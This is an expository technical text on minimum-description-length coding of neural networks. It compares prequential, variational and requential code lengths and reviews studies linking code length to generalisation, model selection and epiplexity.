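The task may also have suited a variational code. There were about 55 labels for each remaining weight, whereas the LeNet-like network for CIFAR-10 had more weights than labels. With so many labels per weight, the posterior is probably narrower and closer to a bell curve. The classical theory, in which the codes have the same leading term, may then be more accurate. ELMo had also learned much about language before the experiment, and neither code length includes the bits needed to encode that knowledge.

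Two flaws bias the prequential lengths in opposite directions. Voita and Titov encoded the second half of the labels with a classifier trained on only the first half, so retraining more often would probably have shortened the code. But their standard training procedure used the loss on a separate set of 40,117 labelled words to determine when to stop. Bob would need those labels too, and the code length doesn't include them.

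The similar lengths don't prove that either code is close to the shortest possible, because two upper bounds can agree while both are loose. Voita and Titov used the same starting architecture for both codes, which makes theirs the better-controlled comparison. Their results still show that a variational code for a neural network need not be much longer than a prequential one.

No newer study seems to compute both codes for the same large image classifiers. Yang and colleagues come closest. They trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and calculated the prequential regret, which is the prequential length minus the final network's log loss on the same labels. They compared it with an estimate of the information in the weights, which earlier researchers had obtained by fitting Gaussian distributions to networks trained on different subsets of the data. That estimate resembles the KL term of a variational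 code but leaves out the bits for the labels. Yang and colleagues judged the two quantities by how closely each follows the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data, rather than by which is smaller.

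## Whether a shorter prequential code means better generalisation

Alice encodes each label with a network that has not yet trained on it, so a prequential code length is a sum of losses on unseen data. The claim that a shorter code means better generalisation can mean three things. The first is that the code length measures how well a training procedure predicts new data on average, over every training-set size from zero up to the full set. This is true by construction. The second is that the procedure with the shorter code will predict better once it has trained on all the data. The third is that the code length, minus the final network's training loss, correlates with the generalisation gap. The second and third claims need evidence.

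### The average over training-set sizes

Suppose the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and write G(k) for the expected log loss on a new example after training on k examples. If Alice retrains after every label, her expected code length is

G(0) + G(1) + … + G(n − 1).

Dividing the sum by n gives the average height of the learning curve, the graph of G(k) against k. If she retrains only between blocks, the sum uses fewer points on the curve and multiplies each by the number of labels in its block. The argument doesn't depend on a prior over the weights or on the architecture.

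If someone picks one of Alice's successive networks at random, its expected loss on a new example is her expected code length divided by n. Likewise, its expected error rate is her expected number of mistakes divided by n. In the best CIFAR-10 run by Bornschein and colleagues, a VGG network made about 6,600 mistakes while predicting 50,000 labels, an error rate of 13.2%. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the average error rate of the successive networks on new images is at most about half a percentage point higher. If the run was selected as the best of 250, the margin grows to about 0.9 points. The average includes the poor networks from early in the run, so the final network's test error was much lower, at 5.8%.

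Duplicates in the data distort the code length less than they distort a held-out test. Bornschein and colleagues imagine a photo collection with three or more near-copies of every photo. Suppose each photo appears exactly three times, there are ten equally common classes, and a program only memorises. If a random 10% of the photos are set aside for testing, about 99% of the test photos have a copy in the training set, so the program scores almost perfectly. In a prequential code, the program must guess whenever a photo appears for the first time, so it needs an average of about 1.1 bits per label. This still understates the 3.3 bits per label it would need on new photos.

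Better generalisation here means a lower log loss, which does not always mean fewer errors. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained a 101-layer ResNet on subsets of ImageNet. During training, its held-out log loss got much worse while its error rate levelled off, because the network was becoming overconfident. When they adjusted its confidence using separate examples, the log loss stayed stable. After this adjustment, log loss and error rate were closely related across architectures and training-set sizes.

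### Three superimposed digits

Bornschein and colleagues (2022) built a task on which held-out loss could not distinguish the candidates. Each image combined three MNIST digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels, and the label was always the red digit. They trained LeNet networks on 100,000 of these images, giving each network only the red channel, red and green, or all three. For each choice of inputs, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings.

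The best networks of each kind did about equally well on held-out images, but the prequential code was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter with the red channel alone than with either alternative. Naming the best of 50 settings takes only 5.6 bits, so the search over settings can't explain the difference. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 images, where it was roughly 0.15 nats per label. Averaged over all 100,000 images, it was 0.003 nats per label, which a held-out test could easily miss. The networks with extra channels had to learn to ignore them, and after that all three kinds predicted almost equally well. The red channel alone also gave the shortest code when Bornschein and colleagues used a fully connected network or a larger convolutional one.

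They treat the code lengths as evidence for Bayesian model selection, which gives odds of about e^300 to 1 in favour of the red-only model. Those odds reflect how well the three procedures predicted the whole sequence, not how accurate the networks were after 100,000 images, when there was hardly any difference between them. Comparing the code lengths did show which inputs the task requires, which is useful to someone who wants to know what determines the labels.

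### A shorter code with more test errors

If two learning curves cross, the procedure that predicts better at the end may still have the longer code, because it has not yet made up for its higher early losses (the catch-up phenomenon).

The ImageNet results of Bornschein and colleagues contain such a case. VGG++ is their name for a VGG network with batch normalisation and weight standardisation, and DeiT-S is a transformer for images. The third column gives the networks' test errors at the end of the prequential run, and the last column gives test errors for the same architectures after conventional training.

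| Network | Code length (million nats) | Test error, prequential run | Test error, conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.97 | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.21 | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 2.35 | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| VGG++ | 2.55 | 36.8% | – |
| DeiT-S | 2.73 | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Code length and test error after the prequential run rank the two networks the same way in nine of the ten pairs. In the remaining pair, VGG++ has a shorter code than DeiT-S but a test error five percentage points higher. VGG++ also has the higher test loss, 1.63 nats compared with 1.40 for DeiT-S, so the disagreement isn't caused by counting errors instead of using log loss.

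DeiT-S had the longer code, despite its lower final test loss, because its early losses were higher. With 1.28 million images, VGG++ averaged 1.99 nats per label over the sequence, which is 0.36 above its final test loss. DeiT-S averaged 2.13, which is 0.73 above its own. If DeiT-S kept its final lead of 0.23 nats per label, it would need roughly 780,000 more images to match the total code length of VGG++. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calls a model simple if a network can learn it from few examples, and measures this by the area between the learning curve and its final level. By that measure, DeiT-S learned a more complex and more accurate model than VGG++ did.

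Model size alone doesn't explain slow early learning. When Bornschein and colleagues made VGG++ narrower on CIFAR-100, it did worse throughout the sequence, including at the start. In the 2020 study, a ResNet-101 with sixteen times the usual number of weights did no worse than the standard one, even with about 2.3 training images per class. A more likely reason is that transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they have to learn more from the data.

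Code length and performance rank more pairs of networks differently when the networks are trained conventionally. DeiT-S has the longest code in the table, but after conventional training it makes fewer errors than ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Its log loss is lower than ResNet-34's (1.22 against 1.25 nats) but higher than ResNet-50's (1.15). Someone who uses code length to choose a network and then trains it conventionally is relying on a score for a different training procedure.

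One remedy is to count fewer of the early losses by starting the sum only after a preparatory training phase, as Fong and Holmes suggest. The resulting score is close to the conditional score of Lotfi and colleagues, and neither gives a code length for the whole data set.

### If learning curves never crossed

The better final network would always have the shorter code if its learning curve lay below the other network's at every training-set size. In 2020, Bornschein and colleagues proposed that this is usually the case for large networks. They hypothesised that if architecture A is expected to predict better than B at one training-set size, it will do so at every other size, provided both networks are well tuned and much larger than they need to be to fit the training set.

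They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. The training sets ranged from a few examples per class to the full data. They trained each network with 30 random seeds on the smaller datasets and five on ImageNet. No two curves crossed by more than the measurement uncertainty. They knew of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis.

Bornschein and colleagues' results also give a reason to include losses from smaller training sets even when only the final network matters. With almost no data, every network performs near chance, and with unlimited data all good networks should approach the same lowest possible loss, so the differences are largest in between. They divided the difference between two networks' losses by its standard deviation across runs. On ImageNet, this ratio was already high with 128,000 images, a tenth of the full set,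 and training on them took four to seven times fewer steps. A prequential sum includes these larger differences, so it may rank networks more reliably than a noisy comparison of their losses after training on the full set, as long as their loss curves don't cross.

The 2020 study estimated code lengths from the areas under these curves. On ImageNet, ResNet-101's code was 87,000 nats shorter than ResNet-50's, and ResNet-152's was another 37,000 shorter, with uncertainties below 20,000. On MNIST, dropout shortened the code of a fully connected network by 254 ± 60 nats. The published table for CIFAR-10 repeats the MNIST figures exactly, so it is probably a mistake and adds no evidence.

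VGG++ and DeiT-S look like a counterexample to the hypothesis, but not a decisive one, because the hypothesis covers only networks so large that doubling their size brings no noticeable improvement, and DeiT-S is a small member of its family. The later study found the reversal between a convolutional network and a pure transformer, a comparison that the 2020 experiments did not include. Those experiments did include a network with an attention mechanism, but it took its image features from a ResNet and its curve stayed close to that ResNet's.

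### Training speed as a substitute

Computing a prequential code takes a special training run. Some researchers instead add up the training losses from an ordinary run, which gives a low total to a network that learns quickly. Only the losses from the first pass are prequential, so a total over several passes is not a code length, and memorisation can lower it.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* provides the theoretical motivation. Its result for infinitely wide networks also holds for linear models trained by gradient descent. If each item is coded with one draw from the posterior, the code is longer on average than the Bayesian code. Each item adds an excess equal to the KL divergence from the posterior before that item to the posterior after it, so the total excess is large when single items change the posterior a lot. In a test where only the first 15 of 30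 inputs carried information about the target, the estimates from gradient descent and the exact marginal likelihood agreed on the best number of inputs to use.

For ordinary networks, the paper offers what it calls preliminary evidence. For several small architectures trained on Fashion-MNIST, with results averaged over ten runs, the summed training losses correlated strongly with the test loss.

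Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, tested the idea on thousands of architectures. They tried to predict which ones would have the highest test accuracy after full training, using at most the first half of the training run. Summed training losses ranked the architectures better than early validation accuracy did on every collection they tried. In another test, they took parts of one large shared network, trained each part on 100 more batches, and compared the rankings with those from separate full training. The rank correlation was 0.70 for summed losses and 0.44 for validation accuracy on one collection of architectures, and 0.30 and 0.11 on a harder one.

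These results support a link between fast learning and good final accuracy, but they are weak evidence about code length. When Ru and colleagues varied how many recent epochs (passes through the data) to include, the last epoch alone worked best, whereas a prequential code includes only the first. They also tried a weighted sum over all epochs. Their recommended weights make this nearly a plain sum, since the first of 100 epochs still counts 91% as much as the last. This sum did better than the last epoch alone when training had only just begun, so early losses carried some information.

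Once the networks start to overfit, their training losses are all close to zero, and validation accuracy eventually ranks them better than this method does. A network that has memorised random labels also has a training loss near zero, so a low loss in the last epoch isn't a reliable sign of generalisation. Ru and colleagues compared only architectures trained with the same settings, and a different learning rate could change the training speed without a matching change in final accuracy.

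### Choosing with a handful of labels

A prequential code might be useful when labels are scarce, because every label counts towards the score and none has to be set aside. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested this for choosing prompts, the wordings that present a task to a language model. The model's weights stay fixed, and it learns only from the examples in its input. Because the model processes these examples in order, a single pass gives the loss on each answer given the examples before it. The sum of these losses is a prequential code length.

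The main test used 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. Perez and colleagues gave nine language models five examples per task and averaged each prompt's code length over all 120 orders of the examples. The prompts with the shortest codes were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate, on average, than the best prompts. Their accuracy gain over an average prompt was only 20% to 40% of the best prompt's gain. For most model sizes, the prompt with the shortest code had about a 55% chance of beating the average prompt. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

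The method did no better at choosing training settings. With 32 examples per task, Perez and colleagues used it to choose among 16 combinations of settings for one way of fine-tuning a language model. The chosen settings averaged 73.4 over eight tasks, compared with 73.9 for an average combination and 77.2 for the best.

Cross-validation also failed in both experiments. The prompts it chose had about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, and the training settings it chose scored 73.0. The problem is therefore more the small number of labels than the use of code length. Suppose one prompt is better than another by an average of 0.1 nats per label, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 nat across labels. If the differences are independent and roughly normal, the worse prompt has the better total over five labels 41% of the time. With 40 labels this happens 26% of the time,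 and with 1,000 labels less than 0.1%. Perez and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average training settings would take several thousand examples.

### Correlation with the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test of the correlation with the generalisation gap, using 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were ResNets with three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. They trained each of the 27 combinations 20 times, with different seeds and different subsets of 15,000 images. They encoded each subset in up to 40 blocks and continued to train the same network from one block to the next. They calculated the correlations using only networks with training accuracy above 85%.

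They used the prequential regret as their predictor and compared it with estimates of how much information the weights or internal activations hold about the data. The table shows how three of these quantities correlate with the gap between test and training performance. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

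| Quantity | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Information in one layer's weights and activations | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The regret did best on every measure. Its lead over the information in all the weights was smaller for rankings than for the straight-line fit, and the combined estimate for weights and activations came fairly close to it on the loss gap. Yang and colleagues took the figures for the other quantities from an earlier paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues that used the same settings and image subsets, so the comparison is between separate training runs.

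The experiment did not test a variational code length. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result for all the weights to the difficulty of fitting the Gaussian distributions used for that estimate. The experiment therefore cannot show that a prequential code follows generalisation more closely than a variational code.

Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions. Let c be the average prequential loss per label, t the test loss and s the final training loss. The regret per label is c − s and the loss gap is t − s, so a change in s shifts both by the same amount. If c, t and s were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would still be 0.5. If the standard deviation of s were twice that of the others, it would be 0.8. Excluding networks with low training accuracy limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Comparing c directly with t would avoid it, but Yang and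 colleagues don't report that comparison.

There is also good reason to expect c and t to be related, because c is an average of losses on unseen images. The block sizes imply that the last block held about 12% of the labels, and Alice would encode it with a network trained on the other 88%. The losses on that block are ordinary validation losses for a network close to the final one. Validation loss on that block alone might track the gap just as well as c does, so it would be the natural baseline for testing whether including the earlier blocks helps.

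On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks, three for each of 33 settings, and again found correlations of about 0.9 or higher. Three networks with strong weight decay had negative regret. Their training accuracies were below 25%, so they fitted the training set badly and had a small gap. The gap is therefore a poor guide for choosing a network. Even a network that has learned nothing and always gives every class the same probability has no gap and no regret.

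### Theorems about the regret

Yang and colleagues also offer a two-step proof that a small regret implies good generalisation, but neither step works as intended. The first step is a theorem that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights. The second uses two further theorems to turn that description length into a limit on test error.

For fixed images, random labels and a training procedure define a distribution T over trained weights. The description length of the weights θ is −log T(θ) if training is deterministic, and bits-back coding reduces it if training is random. Write T(labels | θ) for the probability of each label sequence given that training ended at θ. The theorem assumes that

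p_θ(labels) ≥ T(labels | θ),

where the left side is the probability that the trained network gives to its training labels. Yang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the network fits its labels well and many label sequences lead to the same weights.

But both sides are probability distributions over the same label sequences, and each sums to one. If the left side is larger for some sequences, it must be smaller for others, so the condition can hold for every sequence only if the two distributions are equal. For example, if two equally likely label sequences lead to the same weights, the condition requires the network to give each a probability of at least one half. A network that gives 0.9 to one can give at most 0.1 to the other, which violates the condition.

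The condition also fails if every label sequence leads to different weights. This case seems more realistic, since changing a label usually changes the gradients. T(labels | θ) is then one, but no network with finite weights gives its training labels a probability of exactly one.

Without the condition, the algebra in the proof gives an exact equation:

expected regret = I + KL(P ‖ prequential) − KL(T(· | θ) ‖ p_θ).

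Here I is the information that the trained weights hold about the labels, P is the true distribution of the labels, and both divergences are averages. The theorem leaves out the last term. The regret can still exceed I if the prequential code is inefficient enough to make the middle term larger than the last one, so the conclusion may often be true. But if every image has one definite label and training is deterministic, the same images always lead to the same weights. Their description length under T is then zero, and the conclusion is only the trivial one that the regret is not negative.

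A more serious problem with the limits on test error is that they require describing how the data was split, which always takes too many bits for the limits to be informative. The limits apply to m + n labelled examples, split at random into m for training and n for testing. Since T depends on which images are in the training set, Yang and colleagues describe the split as well as the weights. There are C(m+n, m) possible splits, where C(·,·) is the binomial coefficient. For 15,000 training and 10,000 test examples, specifying one split takes 24.3 kbits.

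The theorem for deterministic training rules out a given number of test errors only if a random split would produce them with a probability below

δ / (2·C(m+n, m)) · 2^(−2·E[regret]/δ),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Consider the worst case, in which the network gets all n test examples wrong and a training examples wrong. If a fixed rule makes a + n errors in total, the probability that a random split puts n of them in the test set is

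C(n+a, n) / C(m+n, n),

which is at least 1/C(m+n, n). The two binomial coefficients C(m+n, n) and C(m+n, m) are equal, δ is below one and the theorem assumes that the regret isn't negative. The threshold is therefore less than half of 1/C(m+n, n), and the theorem never rules out the worst case. With three training examples and two test examples, for instance, the probability is at least 1/10 and the threshold is below 1/20.

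For random training, the theorem gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the error rate on the m training examples and the error rate on all m + n examples. Even with zero regret, this bound is at least ln C(m+n, m)/m nats. The training examples make up a share m/(m+n) of the total, so the overall rates of errors and of correct answers are each at least m/(m+n) times the training rates, and the divergence can't exceed ln((m+n)/m). Since C(m+n, m) is at least ((m+n)/m)^m, the bound is never below this maximum and so rules nothing out. For 15,000 training and 10,000 test examples, the bound is at least 1.12 nats and the divergence is at most 0.51.

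Both limits are therefore trivial for every network and data set, however small the regret. The measured correlations don't rely on the theorems, so they are still evidence, subject to the caveats about the shared training loss and the missing validation baseline.

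## How much of a prequential code describes the trained network

Bob can use Alice's prequential message to recover the labels and train the same final network. Measuring that network's complexity requires a number for the network alone. How to get this number from the message is not obvious because, as Yang and colleagues point out, every bit encodes a label rather than the network's weights.

### The area above the final loss

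To isolate the part that describes the trained network, researchers usually subtract from the total code length the bits that the labels would take if Bob already had the network. The remainder is the prequential regret. On a graph of the loss per label against the number of labels sent, it is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

In the earlier example, Alice sent 10,000 labels in 5,012 bits by retraining after 100 and after 1,000 labels. Suppose the network trained on all 10,000 has a loss of 0.05 bits per label on them. If Bob already had that network, the labels would take 500 bits, which leaves 4,512 bits for the network. Most of this, 3,150 bits, comes from the last 9,000 labels, which Alice sent using a network with a loss of 0.4 bits per label.

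*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) justifies the subtraction with the symmetry of information, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, the shortest program for the network and the data together is as long as the shortest program for the network plus the shortest program for the data given the network. Subtracting the length of the program for the data given the network from the length of the program for both therefore gives the complexity of the network, up to the same small terms.

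But Alice doesn't know these shortest programs. Her code lengths are only upper bounds on their lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too large or too small. Suppose the shortest joint program takes 3,000 bits and the shortest program for the data given the network takes 400, so the network's complexity is 2,600 bits. If Alice's codes take 3,100 and 1,000 bits, she will estimate the complexity at 2,100 bits. Finzi and colleagues add that the theorem does not carry over to programs with a time limit, so even if Alice knew the exact difference, Bob might not be able to rebuild the network in a reasonable time.

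The remainder isn't a message that Bob could decode, either. If Alice sent only the first 4,512 bits, he would get 8,750 labels to train on, but not the final network. The estimate also depends on how often Alice retrains. When she also retrained after 3,000 labels, her message shrank to 3,962 bits, which would cut the estimate to 3,462 bits. The final network would still have exactly the same weights, because she trains it from scratch on the same 10,000 labels.

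### Bits for unpredictable data

Bob can decode the whole message, so Alice could avoid the subtraction by counting all of it as a description of the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, show why this is wasteful. If the items X₀, …, X_{T−1} are independent draws from a true distribution P*, and P_t is the model after training on t of them, the expected code length is

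Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P* ‖ P_t)].

H(X_t) is the entropy of an item, the average number of bits needed to encode it using the true distribution. Alice needs these bits even if her model is perfect and the divergences are zero.

Suppose Alice sends a million flips of a fair coin using Laplace's rule. Her message takes about 1,000,009 bits on average, of which a million are entropy and nine come from her imperfect predictions. At the end, Bob has estimated the coin's bias to within about 0.0005, and he could write that estimate down in roughly ten bits. The message is therefore about 100,000 times longer than it needs to be to describe what he learned, and every further flip adds another bit.

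Subtracting the final model's code length removes the entropy if the model predicts its training data about as well as new data. But the remaining area can still be too large because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the prequential code includes the full distance between the model and the truth for every batch, even though the network learns only a little from each one.

### Letting the network propose its own data

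Requential coding is an alternative that Bob can decode. Alice and Bob train a network, the student, on data it generates. Alice also uses a teacher, usually a network that trains on real data, to choose among the student's samples. The method has five steps.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the student's architecture, initial weights, training procedure, batch size and random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Bob can generate the same list from the seed.
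3. Alice uses the teacher to pick one candidate, with a rule that makes her pick equivalent to a random draw from the teacher.
4. She sends Bob the number of that candidate.
5. Both of them train the student on the chosen batch and return to step 2.

Bob never needs the teacher or the real data. The simplest rule for step 3 is rejection sampling. Suppose a batch is a single token. The student generates *a* or *b* with equal probability, while the teacher generates *a* three times out of four. Alice goes down the list, accepts any *a*, accepts each *b* with probability one third, and stops at the first token she accepts. That token is *a* three times out of four, as if the teacher had generated it.

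More efficient rules bring the average length of each message, in bits, down to at most

KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)) + 5.21,

where Q_t is the teacher and P_t the student. In the example, the divergence is 0.19 bits per token. For a batch of 1,000 independent tokens of this kind, the bound is 209 bits. If Alice sent a particular batch from the teacher using the student's predictions, it would take 1,000 bits. She saves the difference because she doesn't mind which of the teacher's possible batches Bob trains on. As in bits-back coding, she doesn't pay for a random choice that makes no difference.

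Messages are long when the teacher is far ahead of the student, but the student can't learn anything from a teacher that matches it. Qiu and colleagues start both networks with the same weights and train the teacher on real data while the student learns from it. They also average the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise that the student would otherwise have to copy. From time to time, they reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it returns to its earlier loss, which usually leaves it closer to the student than the old teacher was. They pause the student during this retraining, so the reset adds no bits to the code.

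This also helps explain why the area under the loss curve is larger. Finzi and colleagues show that the area is roughly the length of a requential code that uses the final network as the teacher throughout. While the student is one bit per token worse than the final network, coding with that teacher takes about one bit per token, whereas a teacher only 0.02 bits per token better than the student would take about 0.02.

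### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues tested requential coding on transformers with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. They split the web pages in OpenWebText into single characters and those in FineWeb into word fragments. They converted the small images in CIFAR-5M to greyscale and fed them to the model pixel by pixel. Requential coding took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding.

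The full prequential code took more bits than storing every weight as a 32-bit number. The requential code took less than 4 bits per weight, and much less on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. It was also much shorter than the area estimate, so on these data the area greatly overestimates how many bits a network of similar quality needs.

They then varied the number of weights from 1.7 million to 247 million on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and up to a billion on FineWeb. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the smallest model's final loss, because they learn more from each token and so reach a given loss after fewer messages. Storing the weights directly would give the opposite ranking, because larger models have more weights to store.

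Groups of models showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight models with 77 million weights each on the same chosen samples and averaged their predictions. Larger groups needed fewer bits to reach the loss of a single model. However, a larger model or group uses more computation to encode and decode its training data. Qiu and colleagues think small models might compress further if a larger model helped encode their data, so the results do not prove that larger models are inherently simpler.

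### From code length to a guarantee

Because requential coding gives a real code, its length can go into a theorem that limits a model's loss on new data. For a language model trained on D tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the version that Qiu and colleagues use has the form

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

in nats per token. C is approximately L ln 2 / D, where L is the model's code length in bits, and Σ depends on how much the losses vary. The bound applies to a slightly smoothed model, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into its predictions.

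Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, with FineWeb's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At one bit per weight, C ln V and √2·√C add up to 0.64 nats. At four bits, they add up to 2.03 nats. The remaining term, Σ√C, doubles from one bit to four if Σ stays the same. Qiu and colleagues report code lengths near one bit per weight for models trained this way.

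Their bounds were tighter than the ones they calculated for rounding every weight to 4 bits, even though they assumed that rounding caused no loss of accuracy. On OpenWebText, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss fell to 0.26 nats per character for the model with 247 million weights. Among the five largest models, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the bound on the gap will shrink towards zero as models and training sets grow together.

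The theorem averages over the possible next tokens after each passage of the training text but keeps the passages themselves fixed, so its guarantee does not extend to new documents. It also requires the model's description to be short relative to the amount of real data, which is harder to achieve when data is repeated. When Qiu and colleagues trained for several passes on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing, and the best bound came after about one pass.

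### What requential coding cannot do

To compress an existing network (the teacher), Alice has to train a student to imitate it. The code describes the student, whose predictions will differ somewhat from the teacher's. The student must also be a generative model, meaning one that can produce its own training data. An image classifier produces only labels, so Alice would have to adapt the method by having the student propose labels for images that Bob already has. Qiu and colleagues tested only models that generate whole texts or images.

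Sending a real message would usually take far too long, because Alice has to examine about 2^KL candidates to find a suitable one. For the batch of 1,000 tokens above, that is about 2^189 candidates. If she splits the batch into 100 blocks of ten tokens, she needs only about four candidates per block, but the fixed overhead of each message raises the bound to 1,016 bits, slightly more than sending the teacher's tokens directly. Decoding takes only about as long as ordinary training, because Bob generates only the candidate that Alice chose.

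Researchers who only want the code length can skip the search. They draw each batch from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The sum never decreases, so it still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot, and a shorter description of the final student may exist.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use these code lengths to compare data sets instead of models. They ask how much structure a data set contains for an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

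|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, short for epistemic complexity. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

The time limit matters because a short program can produce data that look random. A cryptographic random number generator turns a short secret seed into a long string of bits. With unlimited time, an observer could try every seed and find the one that produced the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with a realistic time limit, such a string has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

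Searching all programs is impossible, so the researchers train neural networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and find the shortest total description for each computing budget. They measure the network's part of the description with either the area under the loss curve or requential coding. The area estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. The estimates correlate well across their data sets, especially within groups of similar ones, but this correlation isn't guaranteed. They recommend the area estimate for rough rankings because it needs only an ordinary training run, while requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower.

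In one experiment, a transformer had to predict the state of a cellular automaton, a row of 64 cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The model saw the initial row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Three rules gave very different results:

- Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the model learned quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low.
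- Rule 30 produces patterns that the model could not predict at all, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low.
- Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

All three rules have equally short descriptions, so epiplexity here measures what the model had to learn to predict the data, not the length of the program that generated it.

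A chess experiment tested whether learning more structure helps on other tasks. One model was trained on each game's moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

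They also found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and the least in CIFAR-5M images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. Qiu and colleagues likewise got longer requential codes for text than for images, and very short ones for random or endlessly repeating strings. The length of a full prequential code could not separate random strings, images and text in this way, because entropy made up most of it for all three.

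The area depends on the amount of data too. Suppose the loss after n tokens exceeds its lowest possible value by (D₀/n)^β, where D₀ and β are constants and β lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the losses over D tokens and subtracting D times the final loss gives

[β/(1 − β)] · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

With β = 0.3, doubling the data increases the area by 62%. A comparison between data sets therefore has to use the same amount of data and compute.

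### Subtracting the loss on new data

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract a different final loss. Their measure for n labels is

prequential length − n × the final network's average loss on test data.

Suppose Alice's final network has a loss of 0.2 bits per label on new images and 0.05 on its training labels. Its excess description length is 5,012 − 2,000 = 3,012 bits, while the area based on training loss is 4,512 bits. The difference of 1,500 bits is the generalisation gap of 0.15 bits per label multiplied by 10,000 labels. This overlap is partly why the regret correlates with the gap.

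Measures based on training loss and test loss can differ on random labels. If Alice encodes 10,000 random labels at the uniform rate and her final network then memorises them, the area based on training loss is the full 33,219 bits, although none of that information helps predict new labels. The excess description length, which uses test loss, is zero if the network still gives every class the same probability on new images. Yang and colleagues object that a measure that needs test data no longer describes the model from training alone. Donoway and colleagues use test loss because they want to measure only what carries over to new data.

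They state that the expected excess is zero whenever the labels are random. This does not hold for a network that memorises the labels and becomes overconfident. The earlier example of such a network had a test loss of 5.9 bits per label, which gives an excess of about −25 kbits. They acknowledge elsewhere that the excess can be negative, and their proof that its expected value is not negative assumes that training never makes predictions on new data worse on average.

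They also argue that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the rule behind the data. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them labels a given input yes. A yes then identifies the rule and provides ten bits. But the learner gave yes a probability of 1/1,024, so Alice also needs ten bits to send it. The label provides only about 0.01 bits on average, and no yes-or-no label can average more than one bit.

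The practical aim is to tell whether fine-tuning, further training on a particular task, teaches a language model something new or merely brings out an ability it already had. The paper is theoretical, but it summarises a companion study of Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. As the training set grew, the excess per token fell steadily if the model already had the ability, but rose at first if the model had to learn it. Randomly permuting the labels brought the excess close to zero.

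The study also trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model. For abilities the model already had, these did worse than full fine-tuning once the excess passed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight. The threshold was more than 1 bit per trained weight for new abilities. Training the model first on multiplication in operator notation cut the information needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. This result is better evidence for the distinction than the curves alone, because the test changed what the model could already do.

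### Predicting which feature a network will use

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses the area to predict when a network will give up a simple clue for a more accurate but more complicated one. Its total cost for a model p with N training labels is

area for p + N × the average loss of p on new labels.

Suppose a network could classify birds by the background, which takes 100 bits plus 0.8 bits per label, or by the bird's shape, which takes 1,000 bits plus 0.2 bits per label. The background gives the shorter total below 1,500 labels, and the shape does above that. If networks behave like good compressors, they should switch from background to shape near that point.

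The experiments trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time, while its shape always determined the label. The networks were predicted to rely on colour with little data and on shape with more.

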